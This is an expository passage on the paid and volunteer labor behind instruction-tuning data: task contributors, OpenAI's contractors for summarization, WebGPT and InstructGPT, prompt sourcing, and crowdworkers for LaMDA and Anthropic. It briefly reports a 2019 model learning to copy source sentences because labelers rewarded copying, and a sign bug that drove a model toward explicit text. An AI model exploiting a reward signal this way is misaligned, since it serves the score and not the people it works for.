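Contributors could draw on existing public datasets or, as in the original collection, on the intermediate records of crowdsourcing projects. They could also invent simple artificial tasks, such as comparing numbers or finding the longest palindrome in a string of letters. The organizers encouraged them to reuse the original guides whenever these were available.

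Wang and colleagues simplified the schema to make contributing easier, merging the definition, the things to avoid and the points of emphasis into one definition and dropping the title and the one-sentence command. AI2's *Introduction* on the project's website describes this as giving up detail for scale. One sample definition on the project page asks only for a tweet to be classified as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

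Each contributor put a task into a single structured file, with a definition, examples and up to 6,500 inputs and answers, and submitted it through GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code. The file then went through three kinds of check:

1. Automatic tests looked for missing fields, duplicate examples and labels that were badly out of balance.
2. One or two experienced contributors reviewed the instructions for clarity and completeness. This usually took four to six rounds over several days.
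3. For English tasks, three crowdworkers rated the instructions, pointed out typos and confusing phrases, and tried some of the examples themselves. One of the authors then revised the text.

In the last check, crowdworkers gave more than 3,000 reviews of the tasks in English, which numbered about 1,040. Wang and colleagues skipped this step for the 576 tasks in other languages because good crowdworkers in those languages were hard to find. They do not report the pay, but the form offered a bonus for useful comments.

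### What contributors received

The main reward was authorship, which only some contributors received. Under an early version of the rules, in *A Repository of Community-Driven Natural Instructions*, anyone who made a "meaningful contribution" would become an author. The organizers provisionally defined this as being among the top 25 contributors or adding at least 10 tasks, and planned to adjust these numbers to keep the list to about 35 authors. The published paper has 40, including the researchers who led the project, so more than half of the 88 contributors were not authors.

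Wang and colleagues thank the students and other contributors as a group and mention no payment to any of them. The task files have a field for contributors' names. As with T0, contributors received academic credit instead of wages, but the threshold for credit was higher than T0's three datasets.

### How much variety the tasks contain

The 1,616 tasks have about five million examples and cover 76 task types and 55 languages. The tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because one dataset could supply many of them. About twenty of the test tasks on cause and effect come from XCOPA, a multilingual version of a small English dataset. Other tasks differ only in how they present the same kind of record.

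Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that most tasks in the collection still call for short responses, which they suggest may reflect the tasks available in the field.

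## Contractors paid to write and rank answers at OpenAI

The academic collections mostly lack stories, explanations and other open-ended answers, which need a person to judge them. OpenAI was already paying people to judge such answers in 2019. That first project went badly enough that its researchers changed how they recruited, trained and supervised people in later projects.

### Fast labels and a model that copied

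In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on people's choices between texts. For two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and people picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. For the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts, and people picked the best of four summaries.

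OpenAI got the labels through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI's software sent Scale an input with four texts, and Scale returned its worker's choice. Offering four texts at once let the worker read the input once for all of them. The written instructions were only a few lines per task, so the researchers also supplied 50 to 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

The labels had to come back quickly because they fed a training run that was still going. The software sent out the model's newest texts for labeling as the model changed, and periodically retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Training paused whenever too few labels had come back.

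Scale had to rework its usual quality control to keep up. A few trusted workers labeled a large set of items, and Scale kept the ones several workers agreed on. It mixed these items in with the real ones as tests and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used for training.

Afterwards, two of the authors labeled samples from two of the tasks to see how good the data was. They picked the same text as each other 62% of the time for happy continuations and 61% for Reddit summaries. An author and a Scale worker matched only 44% and 38% of the time, and two Scale workers 38% and 46%. Random picks among four texts would match 25% of the time. (These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rate between authors and workers, which seems to be a mix-up.)

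Labels of this quality were good enough for the style tasks. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 labels did about equally well.

Summarization took up to 60,000 labels per task, and the model mainly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Scale's workers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

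Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why workers preferred copied text. The first is that the instructions told workers to penalize invented facts and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model that had imitated human-written summaries. But this does not explain why workers ranked copied text above good human summaries. The second is that some workers may have mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is much quicker than judging whether it is good. The researchers did not notice the problem in time, and concluded that data quality limited their results.

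The researchers had little contact with the workers during training runs. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward, so training pushed the model toward the text that people liked least. The instructions told workers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

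### Paid training, feedback and hourly wages

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) returned to the Reddit task with larger models and reorganized the labor. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the work. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge, but dealt with the labelers directly.

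The new process had four main steps:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and hired a few labelers to do the same. They discussed their disagreements and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. Those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers stayed on.
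3. For each comparison, the labeler first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The labeler then rated on a nine-point scale which summary was better, and by how clear a margin.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show people where they had differed from others.

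The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements with individual labelers on video calls. They dismissed the weakest performers.

Labelers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Paying per item rewards shortcuts, such as checking only for copying. An hourly wage removes most of that incentive, although the speed requirement during training still gave labelers some reason to rush. The paper does not give the wage.

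The labels matched the researchers' own much more closely than in 2019. On a subset of comparisons that the researchers also labeled, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because choosing at random between two summaries already gives 50% agreement. But in 2019 the labelers had agreed with the authors far less often than the authors agreed with each other, and there was no longer such a gap. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73%.

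In 61% of cases, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the contractors' comparisons to summaries written by Reddit users. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the Reddit users' summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues report that the training set, part of a collection of 64,832 comparisons, took "thousands of labeler hours" and a lot of researcher time. A fair test of whether comparisons are a better use of labor than demonstrations would need labelers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, which the researchers judged "prohibitively expensive". The imitation models they did test had learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, which cost OpenAI nothing. The experiment therefore shows that paid comparisons beat free demonstrations, but not whether they beat paid ones.

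The researchers trained reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers discarded doubtful labels, and excluding workers with poor agreement rates did not improve it.

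The acknowledgments thank 36 contractors by name. OpenAI paid its contractors a wage, whereas volunteers on the academic collections had worked in exchange for authorship.

### Fifteen minutes for one answer

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) chose a harder task than summarizing Reddit posts, where the summaries are short and the labeler has the source at hand. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web in a text-only browser, quoting passages from the pages it found and writing a paragraph based on them. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

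The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which a contractor used the same browser to research and answer a question. They also collected 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question, with most of the answers written by models. They began with 10 freelancers from Upwork and then added 46 people through Surge AI, a labeling company. The Surge contractors produced about three-quarters of the data. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. All of them first completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. As in the summarization project, OpenAI paid by the hour.

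The five most productive of these 56 people supplied about half of the data. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10. At those rates, the dataset took roughly 5,100 hours of work, not counting trials and discarded tasks. If the top five's share of the hours matched their share of the data, they averaged more than 500 hours each, or about 13 weeks full time. Hiring more people would have sped this up only if some of them were as good and as committed as those five.

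Contractors spent most of each comparison checking claims. They read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim as well supported, weakly supported or unsupported. They then did the same for the second answer, rated the pair on several points and gave an overall verdict. Nakano and colleagues asked them to judge each claim only by whether the references or common knowledge supported it, because independent fact-checking would have been slow and subjective. The researchers knew the usual advice to keep labeling tasks quick and repeatable, but did not see an easy way to split theirs into simpler parts.

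The researchers used only the final verdict for training, and they merged "much better" with "better". They tried training the reward model on the intermediate judgments too, but this brought no significant gain. For most of the project, contractors had to make those judgments in only a tenth of comparisons and could skip them in the rest.

The comparisons helped WebGPT do better than the contractors who wrote its demonstrations, which a model that only imitates them should not do. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on the comparisons. Contractors preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

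### Screening contractors for InstructGPT

InstructGPT overlapped with this work. Its contractors wrote the first demonstrations before the beta opened in January 2021, and WebGPT's question set includes some requests to fact-check answers from an instruction-following model. InstructGPT's contractors had a broader task, because they had to deal with anything a user might ask, including political, sexual or violent subjects. OpenAI chose them with that in mind.

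The company hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe four selection criteria:

1. *Flagging sensitive text.* The researchers marked which of a set of prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings. Candidates marked the same texts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own marks.
2. *Ranking answers.* Candidates ranked several model answers to real prompts by overall quality. Here too the target was about 75% agreement with the researchers.
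3. *Writing answers to sensitive prompts.* The prompts called for some tact. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.
4. *Self-assessment.* Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

These cutoffs were soft. The fourth criterion has no numerical scale, so the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results. They included this criterion because they wanted a team that could recognize offensive content about many groups, but they could not legally hire people based on demographic traits.

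The 75% target for rankings was strict. In the summarization project, OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but a candidate who met the target probably agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

Three of the four criteria concern sensitive content, which made up little of the eventual work. Contractors labeled 0.9% of the training prompts for demonstrations and 6.9% of those for rankings as sensitive, although they did not fill in every label for every prompt. None of the criteria tested knowledge of subjects such as medicine or programming, and OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked.

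### Instructions that kept changing

After onboarding, contractors followed detailed written instructions for each task and asked about difficult cases in a shared chat room, as in the summarization project. The researchers revised the instructions during the project, sometimes because a passage was confusing or inconsistent and sometimes because they had changed their minds about what to measure. At one stage they asked contractors whether each answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because contractors had to guess how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

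Contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed these priorities for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation priorities reflect what they really care about, and that the training priorities avoided hard decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

Some of the finished model's behavior probably came from the instructions given to contractors. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several factors and possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. As with the copied summaries of 2019, the reward model learned what the labelers consistently preferred, but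 this time the preference came from the researchers.

### How contractors ranked answers

In a ranking task, contractors saw a prompt and one model answer at a time. They gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. They then ranked all the answers from best to worst. A published screenshot of the page shows eight yes-or-no questions, so a task with five answers required five ratings, forty yes-or-no judgments and a ranking. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the comparative judgments, as it did for WebGPT.

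OpenAI asked for rankings of four to nine answers, instead of one choice between two, to collect comparisons faster, because the contractor has to read the prompt only once. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The 33,207 prompts in the training set for rankings could yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each prompt had. The true number is lower because the instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs from training. The pairs from one prompt are also not independent, so the 36 pairs from a contractor's ranking of nine answers provide far less evidence than 36 separate comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the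 pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they had it process all the pairs from one prompt together.

### What forty people produced

Contractors ranked answers to 51,094 prompts, of which 33,207 were used to train the reward model and 17,887 only to check it. Each prompt had four to nine answers, so the contractors must have read between about 204,000 and 460,000 model answers. They also did the final evaluations, which this estimate excludes.

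The demonstration set is smaller, with 14,378 items, including 1,653 for validation. The table divides the items by who wrote the prompt and gives lengths in tokens.

| | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 12,845 | 1,533 |
| Average length of prompt | 437 | 153 |
| Average length of demonstration | 38 | 88 |
| Median length of demonstration | 18 | 39 |
| Longest quarter of demonstrations | 41 or more | 88 or more |

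Half of the demonstrations for contractors' prompts have 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence, so the data for InstructGPT's first training stage has some of the brevity that Wang and colleagues found in the academic collections. Answers to customers' prompts were more than twice as long on average, but there were few of them.

Multiplying the averages by the number of items gives about 623,000 tokens of demonstrations, or roughly 470,000 words. That is an average of fewer than 12,000 words for each of 40 people. Even this overstates the amount of separate writing because of how OpenAI built many of the items.

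At the start of the project, contractors used a page that asked for a general instruction with several inputs and answers. One of the paper's examples is the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet," with tweets as inputs and "Positive" or "Negative" as answers. If a contractor supplied five labeled tweets, software could make five training items, each asking for the label of one tweet and showing the other four as solved examples. Varying the solved examples could produce more items without any new writing.

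This explains why the contractors' prompts are so long and the answers to them so short. It also means that people wrote fewer demonstrations than the 14,378 training items, though Ouyang and colleagues do not publish how many. Each customer's prompt needed a fresh answer, so the 1,533 items on customers' prompts are a closer measure of separate pieces of work.

The rankings don't have this problem, since a contractor had to judge a new set of answers for every prompt. Ranking probably took up most of the contractors' time. On average, each of the 40 contractors ranked answers to about 1,280 prompts and accounted for about 360 demonstration items, though the work was probably not spread so evenly, judging by WebGPT. OpenAI did not publish the average time per task. The screenshot of the rating page shows a timer at five minutes and 39 seconds, but it was taken partway through one task, so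 it is weak evidence of the average.

### One label per comparison

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, almost the same as the 72% among labelers in the summarization project. Most comparisons went to only one contractor "for cost reasons," according to the InstructGPT paper.

A simple model can estimate how collecting only one label per comparison affected the data. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that every contractor independently picks it with the same probability *p*. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 72.6% implies that *p* is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong. The majority choice of three contractors is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 93%, so paying for three labels instead of one would cut the errors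 by more than half.

The model is crude because real comparisons vary in difficulty and some pairs have no better answer. But in the earlier project, when Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% the model predicts. They still usually collected only one label each to get through as many comparisons as possible, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT.

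Ouyang and colleagues also note that if only one person ranks a set of answers, nobody can tell which prompts people disagree about. Such disagreement can matter when text disproportionately affects a minority group, for example, because a developer might want to give more weight to the preferences of labelers from that group.

The screening test did not clearly make contractors' rankings more consistent. To find out whether other people would share the first group's preferences, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. Members of this group, who produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, almost five points more than the screened contractors. However, their comparisons may have been easier, and the test screened for sensitivity and agreement with the researchers rather than agreement among contractors.

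### A small team and what its members thought

OpenAI deliberately kept the team small because Ouyang and colleagues wanted close communication with people who did the job full time, which is harder with a large group. The decision fits their experience in 2019, when OpenAI's researchers had no direct way to notice or correct what Scale's workers were doing. The team's small size also limited how much it could produce and whose preferences the model would learn. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the group was far from representative of the people the models would affect.

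Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which matches these figures only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia.

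The survey also covered the job itself. The paper gives percentages, which convert to these numbers of people:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made clear what to do | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

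More than half of the team did not respond, and people who were unhappy with the work may have been less likely to answer or may already have left. The organization that paid the respondents also ran the survey. WebGPT's researchers surveyed their contractors in three rounds using the same five statements. Most respondents were also satisfied with the pay and the work, but a significant minority found it repetitive. That survey went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, which excluded anyone who gave up early.

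Neither survey helps much in estimating what the labor cost. Whether workers consider their pay fair depends on the other work available to them, and respondents to the InstructGPT survey came from at least ten countries, including the United States, Bangladesh, Colombia and Zimbabwe.

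## Where realistic prompts came from

OpenAI's contractors needed prompts before they could write or rank answers. The best source would have been requests people made to a model that followed instructions, but no such model was available in 2020. People seldom typed instructions into GPT-3 because it handled them badly, so OpenAI had few to train on. Without them, it could not build a model that people would give more instructions to.

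### What people typed into GPT-3

When OpenAI opened its API as a private beta in June 2020, it told developers that the API would try to match the pattern of whatever text they sent, and that they could "program" it by showing it a few examples (OpenAI, 2020). Users wrote their prompts to fit this. Ouyang and colleagues could not print customers' prompts, so they invented similar ones, in one list for GPT-3 and another for the early InstructGPT models. The table below is based on those lists.

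| Use | Prompt for GPT-3 | Prompt for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | The heading "Baby name ideas for a boy" and a numbered list with two names filled in | A request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Classification | Several tweets with their sentiment, then one without | A request to rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 and explain the rating |
| Writing | The first lines of an outline for an essay on John von Neumann | A request for a Facebook ad aimed at parents |
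| Rewriting | A sentence in nonstandard English with its correction, then one without | A request to make a formal text more light-hearted |

The division is not strict, since the GPT-3 list includes the plain command "Name some rare gems" and the InstructGPT list includes a set of labeled tweets. But most of the GPT-3 prompts already contain the start of the answer. Training on them would mainly have taught a model to continue a document, which GPT-3 could already do.

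### Three kinds of contractor-written prompts

OpenAI broke the circle by having contractors invent the first prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked for three kinds:

- **Plain prompts.** Contractors made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied.
- **Few-shot prompts.** Contractors wrote one instruction with several inputs and answers.
- **User-based prompts.** Contractors wrote prompts for uses that people had described when they applied to join the API's waitlist.

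OpenAI learned from the applications what people hoped to do with a language model before it had a model that could do those things on request. In *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*, published that September, OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications.

To protect the applicants, OpenAI had a separate contractor read a list of applications and turn them into general tasks, without details specific to any one applicant. For instance, a plan to summarize complaints for a particular airline might have become a task about summarizing customer complaints. Other contractors could then write prompts for the task without seeing the application.

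Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many prompts of each kind they collected. The contractors' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, which suggests that a large share were few-shot prompts, although a plain or user-based prompt could also include a long passage to summarize or rewrite.

OpenAI used some of this data to train its first instruction-following model, which went into beta in January 2021. For most of the project after that, it took new prompts from people using the beta models. Of the three earlier kinds of prompt, only the user-based ones had required a product with a waitlist, and any group that could pay a few dozen people could have collected the other two.

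### Collecting prompts from the Playground

OpenAI took customers' prompts only from the Playground. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI showed a pop-up notice that it could use the prompts to train later models. It also posted this notice in its Slack channel for developers when the beta opened.

OpenAI left out production traffic, the requests that customers' own apps sent to the API, because informed consent was easier to obtain in the Playground. People using a customer's app might never have seen a notice from OpenAI.

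Production traffic would have supplied far more text. In March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, which generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The 31,144 customer prompts in the reinforcement-learning training set average 166 tokens and total roughly 3.9 million words, about as much as OpenAI's models generated in 75 seconds. This compares prompts with model output, but it shows how little of the text passing through the API went into the training set.

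OpenAI then filtered the Playground prompts:

- It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. Someone who tests twenty versions of a prompt often changes only the end.
- It capped the number of prompts from any one source at about 200. Ouyang and colleagues apply the cap to each user ID in the main text of their paper and to each organization in the appendix.
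- It removed personal information from the training prompts. According to OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, human annotators did this, so even the prompts for reinforcement learning, which needed no written or ranked answers, took some human work.
- It assigned each customer's prompts to only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that it tested the models on prompts from people whose data they had not seen.

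The cap probably affected few people, since customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts to the training set for rankings and 6.01 to the one for reinforcement learning. Dividing the number of customers' prompts by these averages gives about 5,000 customers for each set, out of the tens of thousands of developers OpenAI counted in March 2021. The validation sets have much higher averages, about 28 and 32 prompts per customer, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why.

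These 5,000 were not a random sample of the people who might use a language model. During most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group toward OpenAI's own networks. OpenAI dropped the waitlist on November 18, 2021 (*OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, 2021), ten weeks before it introduced InstructGPT. An automatic count also found that at least 96% of the prompts were in English. Still, OpenAI noted in March 2021 that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering.

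### Customers' share at each stage

| Training set | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share | Estimated number of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | 870 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | 5,200 |

Ouyang and colleagues write that their prompt dataset consists "primarily" of text submitted to the API. Customers did supply 59,158 of the 77,076 prompts (77%) in the three training sets combined, but they supplied less than half of the prompts used for demonstrations. A reader who sees only the overall description could easily conclude, mistakenly, that contractors spent their time answering customers' requests.

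The 11% figure probably understates the customers' part in the demonstrations, because OpenAI made several training items from each few-shot instruction that contractors wrote. If the contractors' instructions had yielded five items each on average, a number chosen only for illustration, contractors would have written about 2,260 separate instructions and customers would have supplied 39% of the total. An average of about eight would bring the customers' share to half. Ouyang and colleagues do not publish the real average.

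The split follows from the order of the work. Contractors wrote most of the demonstrations early on, before there were customer instructions to answer. By the time the beta was producing many prompts, OpenAI mainly needed rankings, and then prompts without human answers.

### What customers asked for

OpenAI's contractors sorted the customer prompts in the ranking set into ten categories. The examples below are shortened versions of ones Ouyang and colleagues invented.

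| Use | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | Turn a description of a route into directions |
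| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Summarize a customer service chat, including complaints |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Name the language that some code is written in |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 | Give the moral of a story included in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | List the place names in a news article |

Generation and brainstorming, which have no single right answer, make up 57% of the prompts, while classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18%. But the academic collections favor tasks that a program can grade, and Ouyang and colleagues argue that it is also difficult to get inputs for them as varied as those of real users.

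Contractors also marked 26.3% of the prompts in the ranking set as containing an explicit constraint unrelated to safety, such as a length limit. They marked 15.5% as written for the model to continue, as in the GPT-3 list above, and 7.9% as ambiguous. These figures include prompts the contractors wrote themselves.

The prompts are realistic in that people wrote them for their own purposes and not for pay. But the Playground is where developers try things out, so some prompts were probably tests of what the model could do. The people who wrote them were using an early InstructGPT model and may have avoided tasks it did badly. The contractors who labeled and answered the prompts could not see how a customer planned to use the result.

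### Paying people to talk to a model

Groups that had no product with outside users could hire people to play the part of users. Google did this for LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters. According to *LaMDA* (2022), crowdworkers talked to the model in three collections:

| Purpose | Conversations | Turns | What the crowdworkers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6,400 | 121,000 | Talked about any topic for 14 to 30 turns |
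| Safety | 8,000 | 48,000 | Talked naturally, raised sensitive subjects or tried to make the model break its safety rules, for 5 to 10 turns |
| Factual grounding | 4,000 | 40,000 | Steered the conversation toward requests for information |

Besides talking with LaMDA, crowdworkers judged and edited its responses. For the quality set, five other crowdworkers judged whether each response made sense, was specific and was interesting. If half of the 121,000 turns were LaMDA's, that comes to about 300,000 judgments. For the factual set, crowdworkers decided which claims needed checking, wrote down the searches they would use, and edited the model's responses to include what the searches found.

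Anthropic used a similar method for its assistant but collected choices between answers, as OpenAI had. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the work. A crowdworker typed a request for help with any task that could be done in text, saw two responses, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from the chosen response and typically produced about four choices. In a second version of the task, workers tried to draw harmful responses out of the model and chose the more harmful one.

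Anthropic had the same circular problem as OpenAI, because crowdworkers could not hold a useful conversation with a plain base model. It started with a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like a base model prompted with sample conversations with a helpful assistant, rather than by having people write demonstrations. The researchers collected crowdworkers' first choices with this model and used them to build better models, which then went back to the crowdworkers. In the last phase, they updated the models about once a week for five weeks.

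Anthropic's researchers collected about 118,000 choices for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. At four per conversation, the helpfulness choices came from roughly 30,000 conversations. When the researchers first reviewed the data, about 20 workers on Mechanical Turk had produced around 80% of it, and the researchers kept the best of them for the rest of the project. They also hired people through Upwork, whom they could easily pay by the hour. They chose people by reading samples of their conversations, because they expected good writers with interesting requests to be good judges of answers too. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, well below the figures OpenAI had reported.

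Paid conversations gave Google and Anthropic prompts on any subject, without a waitlist or a notice to customers, but nobody needed the answers. A crowdworker who has to think of something to ask thirty times a day will probably ask for things that are easy to think of and quick to type. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report that messages in their later collection of conversations with volunteer users average 69.5 tokens. Messages in a public set of Anthropic's conversations, from 143 users, average 18.9 tokens, or about one sentence. Anthropic's researchers discouraged repetition, and thought this might have led long-serving workers toward more esoteric conversations.

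Forum posts were a free alternative, and OpenAI used them when it took WebGPT's questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five". The people who posted these questions wanted answers, but they were writing for other people, and few would ask strangers to turn their notes into an email or sort a list of product names. Questions from that forum correspond roughly to open question answering in OpenAI's table, which made up 12.4% of prompts. Search queries have a similar limitation, since people type them to find pages that already exist.

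### Public chat logs after 2022

Researchers outside AI companies could not study real requests to language models in any quantity until 2023. Zheng and colleagues give three reasons. Running a service is too expensive for most groups. Companies keep their users' prompts private, partly for competitive reasons. And users have little reason to visit a site that offers open models when commercial ones are better. OpenAI had a version of the last problem in 2020.

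A university group could have tried to collect prompts in 2021 by building a free chatbot on OpenAI's API, but OpenAI might not have allowed it. The company reviewed every application before launch, and in its 2020 announcement it said that applications that let people generate any text they liked were especially open to misuse.

Zheng and colleagues ran a free website from April to August 2023 where visitors could chat with 25 models. They did not pay visitors, but kept them interested by letting them compare two anonymous models side by side and by publishing model rankings. The site used several thousand hours of computing on Nvidia A100 data-center processors and collected a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. The prompts in OpenAI's ranking set came from about 5,000 customers.

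Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. They paid OpenAI for the answers, and suspended the GPT-4 service for about four months because of its cost. Users' messages average 296 tokens, although a few very long ones raise the average.

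People had also begun to publish their own conversations. Zhao and colleagues count 94,145 in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users posted on a website. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations, dated from April 2023 to October 2025, from public links to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Most were with ChatGPT, which accounted for 94,086 of the 129,584 conversations in a version downloaded in August 2026, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Shared links also have a selection problem, because people usually share a conversation when something about it seems worth showing.

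The large logs show different uses of chatbots. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, an automatic classifier labeled 61.9% of first messages as assistance or creative writing and only 6.7% as coding. Zheng and colleagues grouped 100,000 English conversations by topic and found that most questions concerned coding and software. The methods differed, and so did the users. Many people on Zheng and colleagues' site had come to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such evaluation sessions contain many hostile and sexually explicit prompts near the start. OpenAI's figure of 45.6% for generation likewise describes the developers it had admitted to the API in 2021, and a different set of users would have produced a different mix.

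Some of the logged text does not come from people chatting. Zheng and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and caution that their topic figures may not reflect real use. A later release of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations up to July 2025, has the same problem on a larger scale. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in that release's daily numbers of conversations and addresses toward the end of the period. OpenAI had limited this kind of distortion in its own data by capping prompts at about 200 per source.

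## What the labor cost, in hours and dollars

The papers on FLAN, T0, Natural Instructions, Super-NaturalInstructions and InstructGPT report how many templates, tasks, demonstrations and rankings people made, but none includes a budget. One formula gives a usable estimate:

cost = (items × minutes per item ÷ 60 × hourly rate) + vendor fees + researchers' time

The labor cost of WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model, is the easiest to estimate because its researchers published both the number of items and the average times. Its contractors worked 5,140 hours, which comes to about $77,000 at $15 an hour, excluding vendor fees and researchers' time. Estimates for every other project require at least one assumption.

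### What an hour of work cost

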